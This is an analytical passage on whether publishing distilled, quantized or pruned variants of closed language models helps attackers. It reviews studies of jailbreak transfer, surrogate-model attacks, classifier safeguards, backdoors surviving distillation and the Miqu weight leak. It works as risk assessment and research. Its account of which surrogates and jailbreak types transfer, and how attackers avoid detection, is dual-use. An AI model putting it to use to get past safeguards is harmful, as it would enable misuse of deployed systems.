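Suppose four prompts ask for a bread recipe, a cake recipe, a birthday poem and a wedding speech, and each is linked to its single nearest neighbor. In one model, bread links to cake, cake to bread, poem to speech and speech to poem. The other model has the same links, except that the poem links to cake, perhaps because cake is associated with birthdays. Three links appear in both models and five different links appear in total, so the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6.

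This measure works for models with different sizes and tokenizers, because it compares only which prompts are neighbors. It also uses no harmful prompts, so refusals do not directly affect it.

### Similar models tend to share weaknesses

For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues measured how well a jailbreak's strength on one (the source) predicted its success on the other (the target). They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen jailbreak that works on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen one that fails. A value of 0.5 means the prediction is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The 20 models form 380 ordered pairs, and the team averaged the AUROCs for the two directions between any two models.

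No highly similar pair of models had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs had a high one, so strong jailbreaks can also transfer between models that are not much alike. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) called the overall correlation loose.

Similarity predicted transfer more closely among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models are that large, which gives just 15 distinct pairs. Three of the six are 70-billion-parameter Llamas from successive releases. Models from the same family tend to be more similar, and they also share training data and methods that could make them vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. With so few models, it is hard to tell whether transfer depends on similarity itself or on belonging to the same family. The team also chose to measure similarity four-fifths of the way through the network because that depth predicted transfer best,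 which probably makes the relationship look somewhat stronger than it would on new models.

AUROC also doesn't measure the attack success rate. If only ten of the 10,329 inputs worked on a well-defended target, and those ten were the strongest on the source, the AUROC would be perfect even though the target resisted more than 99.9% of the inputs. An attacker could still find those ten almost immediately by first trying the inputs that were strongest on the source.

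### Students made to order

To test whether making models more similar increases attack transfer, Angell and colleagues trained three students on answers from teachers in other model families. They distilled Qwen-2.5 7B into Llama-3.2 3B, Llama-3.1 8B into Qwen-2.5 7B, and Gemma-2 27B into Qwen-2.5 14B. All three students had already been trained as assistants, so the distillation only adjusted them.

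Each teacher answered 52,000 harmless instructions, and its student trained on the answers in a single pass. Such training tends to make a model refuse harmful requests less often, so the team mixed in 5,120 refusals that the student itself had written in reply to harmful requests. The team sent the teacher no harmful requests during this stage, to imitate an attacker who wants to avoid a company's attention.

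Similarity between the largest student and its teacher rose from 0.28 to 0.42. If two models share a fraction s of each prompt's neighbors, their similarity is s / (2 − s), so this is an increase from about 44 shared neighbors out of 100 to about 59. Similarity in the other two pairs rose by 0.10 to 0.12. Most of the increase came early in training.

The team then tested transfer in two ways. In one test, it took the existing 10,329 jailbreaks, selected those that worked well on the student and measured their average success on the teacher. That average rose in all three pairs as distillation went on.

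The test used the same jailbreaks and the same teacher throughout, so distillation changed only which jailbreaks were strong on the student. Suppose that 100 jailbreaks are strong on a student and 60 of them work on the teacher. If distillation teaches the student to resist 20 of the 40 that fail on the teacher, the transfer rate rises from 60% to 75%, although the same 60 jailbreaks work. The student is now more useful for choosing which jailbreaks to try on the teacher. This helps an attacker who can send only a few suspicious inputs before losing an account, but it helps much less if the attacker can try every jailbreak.

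Something like this happened with a well-known role-play jailbreak called AIM. In the talk, Angell reported that its average strength against the student, Qwen-2.5 7B, started at almost 0.9, while the teacher, Llama-3.1 8B, usually resisted it. After distillation, the student was much more resistant too. Inputs based on AIM would then no longer have counted as strong, and because they mostly failed on the teacher, excluding them would have raised the average strength of the remaining inputs against the teacher.

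The other test is closer to what an attacker would do with a published student. The team ran a version of GCG on each student before and after distillation and tried the resulting attacks on the teacher. In all three pairs, attacks found on the distilled student transferred better than those found on the undistilled one. The undistilled student is an unrelated open-weight model of the same size, so the difference shows how much better a related surrogate works than an unrelated one, which is one part of the marginal effect. The test does not compare using the student with attacking the teacher directly by trial and error.

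### How large was the gain?

Angell said GCG attacks improved marginally for the smallest pair and by about 50% or more, in relative terms, for the larger ones. But the GCG charts in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity* (2025) run only to about 0.1 for the largest pair and 0.24 for the middle pair, compared with at least 0.6 for the smallest. A score of 1 would mean that every attack drew a fully harmful answer from the teacher.

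The largest relative gains therefore occurred where the attacks rarely worked. To use invented numbers, a rise from 0.05 to 0.09 is an 80% increase, but the average attack still achieves very little. An attacker who can make dozens of attempts might care about that increase, but one who can make only three would probably do better with another method.

The existing jailbreaks did much better. The chart for the smallest pair covers roughly 0.9 to 1, so these jailbreaks already worked nearly every time and distillation could have added at most about 0.1. The charts for the other two pairs cover about 0.55 to 0.75 and 0.5 to 0.82, so distillation could have added at most roughly 0.2 and 0.3. The actual gains may be smaller, because each chart's range also includes differences between stronger and weaker jailbreaks.

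Angell suggested that the gain grows with model size, and depends more on the student's size than the teacher's. Three pairs are not enough to establish this, because the largest pair also involved different families and started from different levels of transfer. If Angell is right, a developer has more reason to worry about publishing a capable mid-sized student than a tiny one.

### Does similarity cause transfer?

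Angell and colleagues changed the student and saw transfer rise, which is better evidence than a correlation and shows that this kind of distillation improves transfer. It is less certain that similarity is the reason, because distillation also changes the student's style, its knowledge and which requests it refuses.

The 2025 paper stated that the added similarity "causally improves" transfer. The conference version, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2026), says instead in its abstract that increasing similarity through distillation "systematically increases transfer". Angell also acknowledged in the talk that similarity might be a proxy for the actual cause.

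The timing gives some reason for doubt, because transfer did not follow the same curve as similarity, which jumped early and then leveled off. The team attributes this to having measured similarity at only one layer, while a jailbreak's success depends on the whole model. That is plausible, but it also means the measure misses part of what determines whether a jailbreak works.

A useful control would be to train the same student on answers from a third, unrelated model. If transfer to the original target rose just as much, further training of any kind would explain the gain. At the talk, an audience member raised a similar possibility about the student's new resistance to AIM, and Angell replied that there was not enough evidence to tell the explanations apart.

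Another listener offered a counterexample. A Llama model would represent harmless prompts almost identically before and after refusal training, but it would refuse harmful requests only after that training. Likewise, a published student that shares only the teacher's first stage of training could score as very similar to the teacher, yet an attacker could learn little from it about the teacher's refusals.

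There is also a simpler explanation, that a student shares its teacher's weaknesses because it behaves like the teacher, whatever happens inside. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, give a small mathematical model that makes the distinction clear. A network turns an input x into a representation φ(x) and computes its output from that:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

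Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in the representation. A second network could rotate every representation and adjust its weights to compensate, so that it gives the same output as the first for every input. A text jailbreak for one would therefore work on the other, even though their internal numbers look completely different.

In practice, no student matches its teacher this exactly. But distillation trains the student to produce the teacher's outputs, so it should bring the student closer to an exact match whether or not the representations have any separate effect. The similarity measure cannot distinguish the two accounts, because it ignores rotation and would score these two networks as identical.

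Older work on image classifiers suggests that internal representations affect how well attacks transfer. *Knowledge Distillation Beyond Model Compression* (2020) trained students with several distillation methods and tested attacks built on the teacher against them. The attacks transferred significantly better to students that learned to mimic the teacher's internal representations than to students that mainly imitated its outputs. The concern for a closed teacher is transfer in the other direction, from student to teacher. If the same pattern held there, distilling from outputs, the usual method for language models, would be less dangerous than distilling from representations.

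### Attacks that do not transfer

Attacks often transfer poorly between unrelated language models. Angell and colleagues call transfer inconsistent and sometimes elusive, particularly against models with heavy safety training. They cite *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* by Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), whose title is a reply to the 2023 claim that one piece of added text could break many models.

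Image jailbreaks have transferred even less well. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) looked for images that would jailbreak vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. The images worked on the models they were optimized against but transferred little or not at all to others, even when the researchers optimized one image against eight models at once. Rando and colleagues independently reached a similar result the same year.

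Gupta and colleagues, whose team included Schaeffer, explain the failure with the same mathematical model. In the vision-language models they studied, a component called a projector converts the picture into numbers that the language model can read. Each model has its own projector, so a picture acts less like a shared input and more like a change δ made directly to the representation. That change alters the first network's output by w · δ. In the second network, where Q is the rotation that relates the two, the effect is w · (Qδ). If the attacker chooses the most damaging δ for the first network, the fraction of the harm that carries over is

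fraction = cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. With only two numbers in the representation and a quarter turn between the networks, the cosine is 0 and the attack does nothing. For a random rotation of 4,096 numbers, the size of the representations in Llama 3 8B, the typical fraction is about 0.012 in either direction. Around 1% of the effect survives, and half the time it pushes the output the wrong way.

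The team's experiments fit this account. Text found by attacking two vision-language models at a time had success rates ranging from 0% to 100% on 14 other models. It seemed to transfer better between models that contained the same language model.

The team also tested closely related models by fine-tuning one 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three datasets and saving 13 versions along the way. It attacked them with soft prompts, which are lists of numbers given to the model in place of converted tokens. Soft prompts mostly failed to transfer between independent models, but many worked as well on another of the 13 versions as on the one they were developed on. The average cosine similarity between the versions' representations was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models.

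An outsider cannot send a soft prompt to a hosted model that accepts only text and images, so image jailbreaks are a more realistic concern. If a variant kept the parent's projector and most of its weights, as a quantized or lightly pruned copy might, images that broke the variant could also break the parent. Images that broke a distilled student with its own projector would probably fail on the parent, for the same reason that images fail to transfer between unrelated models. Gupta and colleagues did not test compressed variants, or models that process images and text together from the first layer. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a later version of their work, keeps the condition that attacks on representations transfer only between models whose internal geometries correlate.

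How often a text jailbreak transfers also depends on its type. Angell and colleagues report in their 2026 abstract that persona-based jailbreaks transferred far more often than those that disguise a request with a cipher. In the talk, Angell added that text found by searches like GCG transfers less well than the original paper suggested. As with quantized copies, the jailbreaks that transfer best seem to be those an attacker can write without downloading anything.

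These failures don't show that students are safe to publish. Most of them involved unrelated models, which an attacker would use if no student were available. The less an attacker can do with unrelated models, the more a student could help.

### Official students and homemade ones

Angell and colleagues also tried distilling within a family, for example from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters into one with 3 billion, but this barely changed how similar the models' representations were. They suggest that a student's representations can only get so close to its teacher's, and note that developers often distill their small models from larger ones or train both on the same data. Official small models may therefore already be about as similar to the larger models in their family as distillation can make them.

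If so, an attacker who downloads an official small model already has the similarity that the team had to create between families. But it would also mean that shared data can produce much of the same effect as distillation. A sibling such as gpt-oss might then be nearly as useful to an attacker as a distilled student, and a developer who avoided distillation but reused everything else would gain little safety. However, the experiment measured similarity, and a small change in similarity does not rule out a change in how well attacks transfer.

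The 20 models include all three sizes of Gemma 2, and the two smaller ones were probably distilled from the largest. Running the GCG test on these three, with unrelated models of the same sizes as a baseline, would measure the effect of official distillation much more directly.

Withholding an official student removes only part of the danger, because anyone who can query a model can collect its answers to harmless questions and train their own student on them. Alibaba charges $1.50 per million input tokens for Qwen4-Max, so sending 52,000 prompts of 50 tokens each would cost $3.90, plus the price of the answers. Fewer prompts might be enough, since Angell said in the talk that the training data was roughly 5,000 answers and 500 refusals. All of the team's experiments, including the 2 million responses, took less than two weeks on one server with eight GPUs.

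A homemade student is still not a full replacement for an official one. The official student may have learned from the teacher's complete probabilities over a vast amount of text, while an outsider usually sees only the finished answers. Collecting thousands of answers also leaves a record with the company, which may have commercial reasons to look for customers copying its model. If the company uses the teacher only internally, as with Behemoth, outsiders can't distill it at all, and the published student is the only one they can get.

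The team measured similarity, trained students and tested transfer only on models whose weights anyone can download, and the largest teacher it distilled had 27 billion parameters. A closed flagship model may have more thorough refusal training and be many times larger than any student. It also has external safeguards, which these experiments left out. Tests on commercial systems can show whether attacks developed on open models succeed at all, but they rarely involve a known student of the target.

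### What a student inherits

Attacks found on a student would be especially informative about its teacher if the student had inherited the teacher's refusals and flaws. Students do not seem to learn refusals from harmless answers alone. When Angell and colleagues left the refusals out of the training data, the student stopped refusing. The AIM jailbreak is a partial exception, because the student became more resistant to it without seeing the teacher refuse anything. Angell warned against drawing broad conclusions from this, since AIM was also the jailbreak with the largest gap between models.

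Training a student on its teacher's refusals can make the student easier to jailbreak. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* describes an attempt to teach three open models the refusals of OpenAI's closed o1-mini, using about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in many languages. After the training, jailbreaks succeeded more often on all three students, by up to 16.6 percentage points. So even a student trained on its teacher's refusals can have weaknesses that do not come from the teacher, and an attacker who finds one of these learns nothing about the teacher.

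Unwanted traits can also pass through data that looks harmless, an effect called subliminal learning. In an example that Angell described, researchers prompted a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to love owls too. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how large the effect is for safety in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*. They altered the behavior of two teachers, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by varying amounts, and distilled students from them using only benign data.

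A backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, is harder to pass on. If the trigger never occurs in the text used for distillation, the teacher never displays the behavior and the student has nothing to copy. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker who plans for distillation can build backdoors that survive it. Someone who had tampered with a closed teacher could then find the same backdoor in its published student. An outside researcher with access to the student's weights could also find it and warn the developer.

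## How well do such attacks work against real closed systems?

Jailbreaks developed on open models often work on closed commercial ones, and in some cases they succeed on most attempts. Researchers know much less about whether jailbreaks work better when they are developed on a model related to the target. The published tests used siblings or unrelated models as surrogates, and none used a model that its developer has acknowledged compressing from the closed target.

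### Open relatives as stand-ins

Xiang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models*, came closest to a direct test. They mainly studied an attacker who sends the same harmful request to several models and needs only one of them to answer. In an appendix, they tried this attack on four closed models that accept images as well as text.

The team chose an open surrogate for each closed model. For Qwen-VL-Max and GLM-4V-Plus, it used small open models from the same developers. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, it used Gemma 3, which Google built with the same research and technology as Gemini. For GPT-4o, it used MiniGPT-4, an open model from a different developer that earlier researchers had often used for this purpose. The team does not claim that any surrogate was compressed from its target, so the related surrogates count as siblings.

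On each surrogate, the team trained a program to generate pictures that would make a model answer harmful requests. It then tried the attacks on the closed models and used a separate judge model to identify harmful answers. The table compares an existing method, which trains the picture generators separately, with the team's own, which trains them together so that each specializes. The last two columns are attack success rates in percent.

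| Closed target | Open surrogate | Same developer | Existing method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Max | Qwen2-VL-7B | Yes | 43.6 | 51.2 |
| GLM-4V-Plus | GLM-4V-9B | Yes | 52.1 | 61.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemma 3 | Yes | 38.9 | 46.1 |
| GPT-4o | MiniGPT-4 13B | No | 47.7 | 55.2 |

GPT-4o was the only target without a sibling surrogate, yet attacks succeeded against it more often than against Qwen-VL-Max and Gemini 1.5 Pro. So a transfer attack can work without a sibling. The table doesn't establish whether siblings help, because every target had a different surrogate. GPT-4o may have been easier to attack than Gemini, in which case Gemma 3 could have produced the lowest success rate even if it was the best possible surrogate for Gemini. MiniGPT-4 also has some connection to GPT-4o, because its language model, Vicuna, was trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

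Answering this question requires attacking the same target from different surrogates. Xiang and colleagues did something similar by pairing surrogates and targets at random, and they report that matched pairs did better than random ones. They give no figures, so the size of the advantage is unknown. Randomly pairing four surrogates with four targets also matches one surrogate with its own target on average, which would make the advantage look smaller unless the team excluded such matches.

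The success rates on the surrogates raise another doubt. With the existing method, the attack worked on 38.5% of requests to the surrogate, Qwen2-VL-7B, but on 43.6% of requests to the target, Qwen-VL-Max. An attack tuned to one model should normally work best on that model. Perhaps Qwen-VL-Max was already more willing to answer such requests. The appendix gives no success rate for the same requests without the attack, so it is unclear how much the pictures contributed. The GPT-4o result looks more normal, with success falling from 74% on the surrogate, MiniGPT-4, to 47.7% on GPT-4o.

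These rates are also surprisingly high for image jailbreaks, which transferred poorly in earlier studies. The existing method starts from a picture of a scene that fits the request and then adjusts it. Any capable model can recognize such a scene, so the attack may transfer because of what the picture shows rather than because the models process it similarly. If so, whether the models are related would matter less for this kind of attack than for most others.

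For 69.5% of the requests, at least one of the four closed models gave an answer under the existing method. That share would have been about 91% if the models had failed independently, so they tended to refuse the same requests. But 69.5% is still 17 points higher than the rate for the most vulnerable single model, so an attacker who only wants an answer can try a rival's model instead of looking for a better surrogate.

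GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and the rates may not hold for the closed models on sale now.

### Attacks found on gpt-oss

*ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) tests text jailbreaks on more recent models. The team's program writes invented conversations that lead up to a harmful request, tries them on a model and builds on the ones that draw the most harmful answers. It needs only the model's answers, not its weights. The team ran it on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models. They then took 40 attacks that had scored 5 on a harm scale of 0 to 5 and sent them unchanged to five closed models.

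| Closed model | Developer | Score of 4 or 5 | Score of 5 | Score of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | OpenAI | 90.0% | 27.5% | 0 of 40 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 70.0% | 17.5% | 4 of 40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 70.0% | 22.5% | 2 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 17.5% | 7.5% | 26 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 15.0% | 5.0% | 25 of 40 |

A score of 4 means nearly complete instructions that a competent person could finish with modest extra work. By that standard, the attacks worked on OpenAI's two models 80% of the time on average, on Google's 70% and on Anthropic's 16%.

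The attacks worked on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash equally often, 28 times out of 40, even though gpt-oss shares a developer with GPT-5 and has no known connection to Gemini. Gemini also gave slightly more of the most harmful answers. These results don't show that attacks transfer better within a model family, but they don't rule out a moderate advantage either, because with only 40 attacks, chance could produce or hide a gap of about 20 percentage points between two models. The team also did not test the same five models with attacks found on an unrelated surrogate, which would have shown whether GPT-5 is especially vulnerable to attacks from its own family.

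The absolute rates also need some caution. The judge was gpt-oss-120b itself, and the search had selected attacks for scoring well with that judge. No people checked its scores. (The source of the 40 attacks is slightly unclear too, since the paper's main results have only 36 of 50 requests reaching a score of 5 on gpt-oss-120b.)

### A family effect among open models

The same paper contains better evidence about kinship between models, although Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues do not present it that way. They ran the search on four open models, then tried the attacks found on each model against the other three. The table gives the percentage of attacks that scored 4 or 5.

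| Found on | Tried on Qwen3-8B | Tried on gpt-oss-20b | Tried on Llama 3.1 70B | Tried on gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | – | 16 | 64 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82 | – | 70 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92 | 8 | – | 6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 70 | 72 | 46 | – |

The last column resembles the case where a developer publishes a small model and keeps a larger one closed. Attacks from the smaller gpt-oss model worked on the larger one 24% of the time, compared with 2% and 6% for attacks from unrelated models.

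The team explains the pattern mainly by arguing that attacks found on tougher models carry over to weaker ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because attacks from gpt-oss-120b, the toughest of the four, did worse on Llama than attacks from the smaller Qwen3-8B.

A simple calculation separates kinship from the general quality of a surrogate. It takes the advantage of gpt-oss-20b over Llama as a source of attacks on gpt-oss-120b, and subtracts its advantage over Llama on a model related to neither:

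family effect = (24 − 6) − (82 − 92) = 28 percentage points

Against the unrelated Qwen model, gpt-oss-20b was the worse source of attacks, which makes its success against its own sibling more striking. With Qwen as the rival source and Llama as the unrelated target, the effect is (24 − 2) − (70 − 64), or 16 points. The effect is much larger for attacks from the larger gpt-oss model to the smaller one, at 74 to 86 points by the same two calculations.

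All the attacks in a column faced the same target and the same judge, so a lenient judge would not easily produce this pattern. But the percentages appear to be out of only 50, so 24% would be 12 successes. The experiment also has only one family pair, the two gpt-oss models, and OpenAI has not said whether it made one from the other. Being from the same family made no visible difference in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (Sun, Oprea and Wong, 2026), a study of AI tools that scan code for security flaws. Text developed on a Qwen model fooled a larger Qwen model and an unrelated Llama model more than 99% of the time.

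An attacker who could query gpt-oss-120b freely would have had little need for the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Searching for attacks directly on the larger model succeeded for 40% of requests within 10 attempts each, 74% within 50 and 90% within 100, so a surrogate model could have added at most 10 percentage points at 100 attempts. A single attack transferred from gpt-oss-20b worked for 24% of requests, a clear improvement on the 8% for jailbreaks that people had already written and 0% for plain requests. The comparison with direct search at 10 attempts is harder to judge, because an attacker with the smaller model could also send ten different attacks, and the team did not measure how often at least one would work.

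### Transfer compared with direct querying

*OTora* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on the same closed model. The attack aims to slow an AI agent down rather than jailbreak it. It places text where the agent will read it, so that the agent spends time on needless reasoning but still completes its task.

The team developed the attack against an online shopping agent running on the open model Llama 3.1 70B, where it worked 87% of the time. The same attack, unchanged, worked 26% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 21% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, neither of which is related to Llama. When the team instead developed the attack by querying GPT-3.5 Turbo directly, it worked about 48% of the time on shopping agents, more than twice the rate of the transferred attack, and as little as about 30% on other types of agent.

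The first stage of the search cost less than $10 on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it took 4,310 calls to the model, enough to be conspicuous. A surrogate may therefore help more by avoiding thousands of suspicious calls than by raising the success rate.

Much of the drop in transfer may come from attacks being fitted too closely to one task, rather than from differences between the models. When Li and colleagues kept the same Llama model and shopping agent but changed the tasks, the attack's success rate fell from 87% to 31%. An attack this dependent on its task would often fail on a new one even against a perfect copy of the model, so developing it on a very similar compressed variant would not solve the problem.

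Direct attacks seem to work better for jailbreaks as well. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues cite concurrent work that optimized attacks directly against GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash and reached a success rate of at least 90% on each, compared with 70% for their own unmodified attacks. The two studies differ in other ways, so the 20-point gap is only a rough indication.

### How much does a related surrogate add?

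If only refusal training protects the parent and the attacker can make only a few attempts, using a related surrogate instead of an unrelated one probably raises the success rate of each attempt by 0 to about 20 percentage points. The upper end comes from the gpt-oss pair. The tie between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash is compatible with no effect. The unquantified result from Xiang and colleagues suggests some effect, as does Angell and colleagues' finding that attacks transferred better from a student after distillation, though success stayed low in the larger pairs.

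Access to the compressed model probably adds almost nothing to the success rate of an attacker who can query the closed model hundreds of times per request, because direct search against it already works so well.

Both figures are judgments from thin evidence, not statistical intervals, and the true effect could be well above 20 points for some pairs. Attacks found on gpt-oss-120b worked on its smaller sibling 72% of the time, compared with 8% and 16% for attacks found on unrelated models. This test measured transfer from the large model to the small one, whereas a developer that publishes only the small model needs to know about transfer in the other direction. Still, the result hints that attacks may transfer best from models that are hard to break to models that are easier to break. If so, strengthening the small model's refusals would make it safer but perhaps also a better surrogate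 for attacking the larger model.

### What a downloaded variant cannot reproduce

All of these estimates leave out a hosted model's external safeguards (classifiers, monitoring and account controls), which a downloaded model lacks. Those safeguards may be strongest around the most dangerous models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes stronger safeguards for the release of Astra, the company's first model to reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes monitoring and safeguards that block misuse of released models.

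Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the clearest measurements of how well such safeguards work. In 2025, it tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, some designed to evade classifiers. It reports that 86% succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% succeeded when classifiers checked inputs and outputs. In a separate public challenge, outsiders found one universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works across many harmful questions.

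The first system increased computation by 23.7%. Its successor, which Anthropic describes in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), adds about 1%. A simple detector checks every conversation using the numbers Claude computes internally, and passes suspicious conversations to a more powerful classifier. Testers found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak over more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. The system refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of real use.

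A rough calculation shows how much this could shrink the effect of a release. A harmful answer reaches the attacker only if it gets past both layers:

success = P(refusals fail) × P(safeguards fail, given that refusals fail)

In Anthropic's 2025 test, adding a classifier cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, so about 5% of the jailbreaks that would otherwise have worked still did. If the same ratio applied to the gpt-oss pair, the success rate of attacks developed on the sibling would fall from 24% to 1.2%, and that of attacks developed on an unrelated model from 6% to 0.3%. The sibling's advantage would shrink from 18 percentage points to about 0.9. With five independent attempts, an attacker would have about a 6% chance of succeeding at least once using the sibling and 1.5% using the unrelated model. The true ratio will differ between companies and attacks, and it may well be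 lower for jailbreaks found on a variant, since the attacker has never tested them against the classifier.

Jailbreaks that get through may also yield worse answers. On GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science, some methods that defeated the earlier classifiers cut the model's score from 74% to as low as 32%.

The protection is uneven, however, because Anthropic's classifiers mainly cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, needed 5 hours to break safeguards on biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful content. A related surrogate probably matters most for those less protected subjects. The classifiers are also unlikely to explain most of Claude's resistance to the 40 attacks from gpt-oss, because only 10 of the 50 requests behind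 that study concerned chemical or biological harm. Claude's training probably accounts for more of it.

Safeguards have become harder to beat. Davies reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months, and that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems. In 2026 the AI Security Institute needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Persistent querying can also defeat external safeguards, and the institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports successful jailbreaks against every model the institute has tested.

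Monitoring and account bans make offline preparation more attractive to attackers, but they also make it harder to find out which of the prepared attacks work. The published copy also gradually becomes a worse guide to the closed model, because the company can retrain the closed model after discovering an attack while the copy stays the same.

Some releases could help attackers get past the safeguards on a closed model. In 2025 OpenAI published safety classifiers for other companies to use. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute told Fortune (2025) that this could in theory make the safety systems on OpenAI's main models easier to bypass, but that the company probably considered the risk low because it has other safeguards. A close copy of a closed model, such as a lightly quantized one, might raise a similar problem for detectors like Anthropic's, which use the model's internal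 numbers. The copy's internal numbers would be nearly the same, so an attacker could use them to train a similar detector and test attacks on it. A distilled student would be much less useful for this, because its internal numbers need not match its teacher's.

### The missing experiment

An experiment to settle the question would have four groups attack the same closed parent. The first would have the parent's official compressed variant. The second would have unrelated open models that are as capable as that variant and as hard to jailbreak, since a surrogate's resistance to jailbreaks seems to affect how well attacks transfer. The third would train one of those unrelated models on the parent's answers to harmless questions and use the resulting student as its surrogate. The fourth would have no surrogate and could only query the parent.

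Every group would get the same requests, attack methods, computing time and number of harmful queries to the parent. The experimenters should count the harmless queries used to train the home-made student separately, because they are less likely to get an account banned. They should also report success after 1, 5, 50 and 500 harmful queries. For a budget of k queries, the marginal effect would be

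marginal effect(k) = V(k) − max[U(k), H(k), D(k)]

where V is the success rate with the official variant, U with the best unrelated model, H with the home-made student and D with direct querying alone. The highest of several noisy measurements is usually a little too high by luck. To avoid this, the team could choose the best alternative on half of the requests and measure the difference on the other half.

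An 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 24% and 14% would require about 240 requests per group, so 40 or 50 would not be enough. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take more than 1,000 per group. Giving every group the same requests should reduce these numbers somewhat. People would also need to check a sample of the judge's scores.

The comparison between the official variant and the home-made student matters most for policy. If both beat the unrelated models by the same amount, withholding the official variant would achieve little for a parent that anyone can query. If only the official variant beat them, its advantage would come from the release. If neither did, kinship would not be a concern, at least for that parent.

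The team should run every test twice, with the parent's external safeguards on and off. Only the developer can switch them off, and developers already have much of what these tests require. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on fixed sets of jailbreaks and on jailbreaks that unfold over several messages. Attacks found on gpt-oss could be tested alongside these, though gpt-oss is only a sibling. Outsiders could run the tests with safeguards on if the developer gave permission and confirmed which open model came from the parent. Alibaba's promised small Qwen4 models would be a natural choice if they derive from Qwen4-Max.

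## What does a released variant reveal about the parent's weights and training?

Anyone who downloads a variant can examine it for information about the parent, even if the parent never left the company's servers. A jailbreak, by contrast, is useful only if the attacker can send it to the parent. How much people can learn about the parent's weights depends mainly on the compression method, while what they can learn about the training data depends more on what the two models were trained on.

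### Quantized copies

A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. Nobody can calculate the missing 840 billion bits from the smaller file, because a huge number of different 16-bit models round to the same 4-bit one. But each original weight must lie in a narrow range around its rounded value, so almost any model that fits the file will behave much like the parent. An attacker therefore has little use for the exact original, and publishing the 4-bit copy is nearly equivalent to publishing the parent.

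Mistral, a French AI company, lost control of a model this way in January 2024. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, a user called Miqu Dev posted an unfamiliar 70-billion-parameter model on Hugging Face around January 28. Some people guessed that "Miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked)" copy of an old model, which Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2. He does not seem to have demanded its removal, and apparently commented on the post that the uploader "might consider attribution".

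The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that early testers found the rounded copy as good as or better than Mixtral, Mistral's best open model, on most tests.

A user called 152334H soon converted the leaked 5-bit file to a 16-bit format. The conversion wrote the same rounded values in a longer format, like writing 0.3 as 0.3000, so it could not restore the lost digits, although a researcher quoted by VentureBeat called the result a "good unquantized version". The longer format is easier to use with common fine-tuning tools, which may be why the converted version became popular. Its page lists 25 fine-tuned versions and 50 merges, which are models made by combining its weights with those of others. People built on the leaked copy as they would on any open model, even though 152334H's license forbade merging.

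Miqu is an imperfect example because the original model was never a closely guarded flagship. It began as a public Llama model, and Mensch said that Mistral had distributed it "quite openly". There also seems to be no public comparison of Miqu with the 16-bit original to show how much the rounding degraded the model.

### Pruned copies

A pruned copy can reveal almost as much as a quantized one if nobody retrains it. If the developer only zeroed the weights whose absolute value was below a threshold, the file contains the parent's other weights exactly. It also narrows the range of the deleted weights. If the threshold was 0.01, for example, each was between −0.01 and 0.01. The threshold can be estimated from the smallest absolute value among the surviving weights.

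Removing whole neurons and channels hides more of the parent's weights. Suppose a developer keeps three-quarters of a layer's inputs and three-quarters of its outputs. The released file then contains 9/16, or about 56%, of the layer's weights and does not directly limit the values of the other 44%.

Developers also retrain models after cuts this large, which changes the remaining weights. NVIDIA's Minitron is about half the size of its parent, so at most about half of the parent's weights could have remained, and retraining changed those. An attacker could add new neurons and train them to imitate the parent's answers, but this would not recover the parent's missing weights.

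### Distilled students

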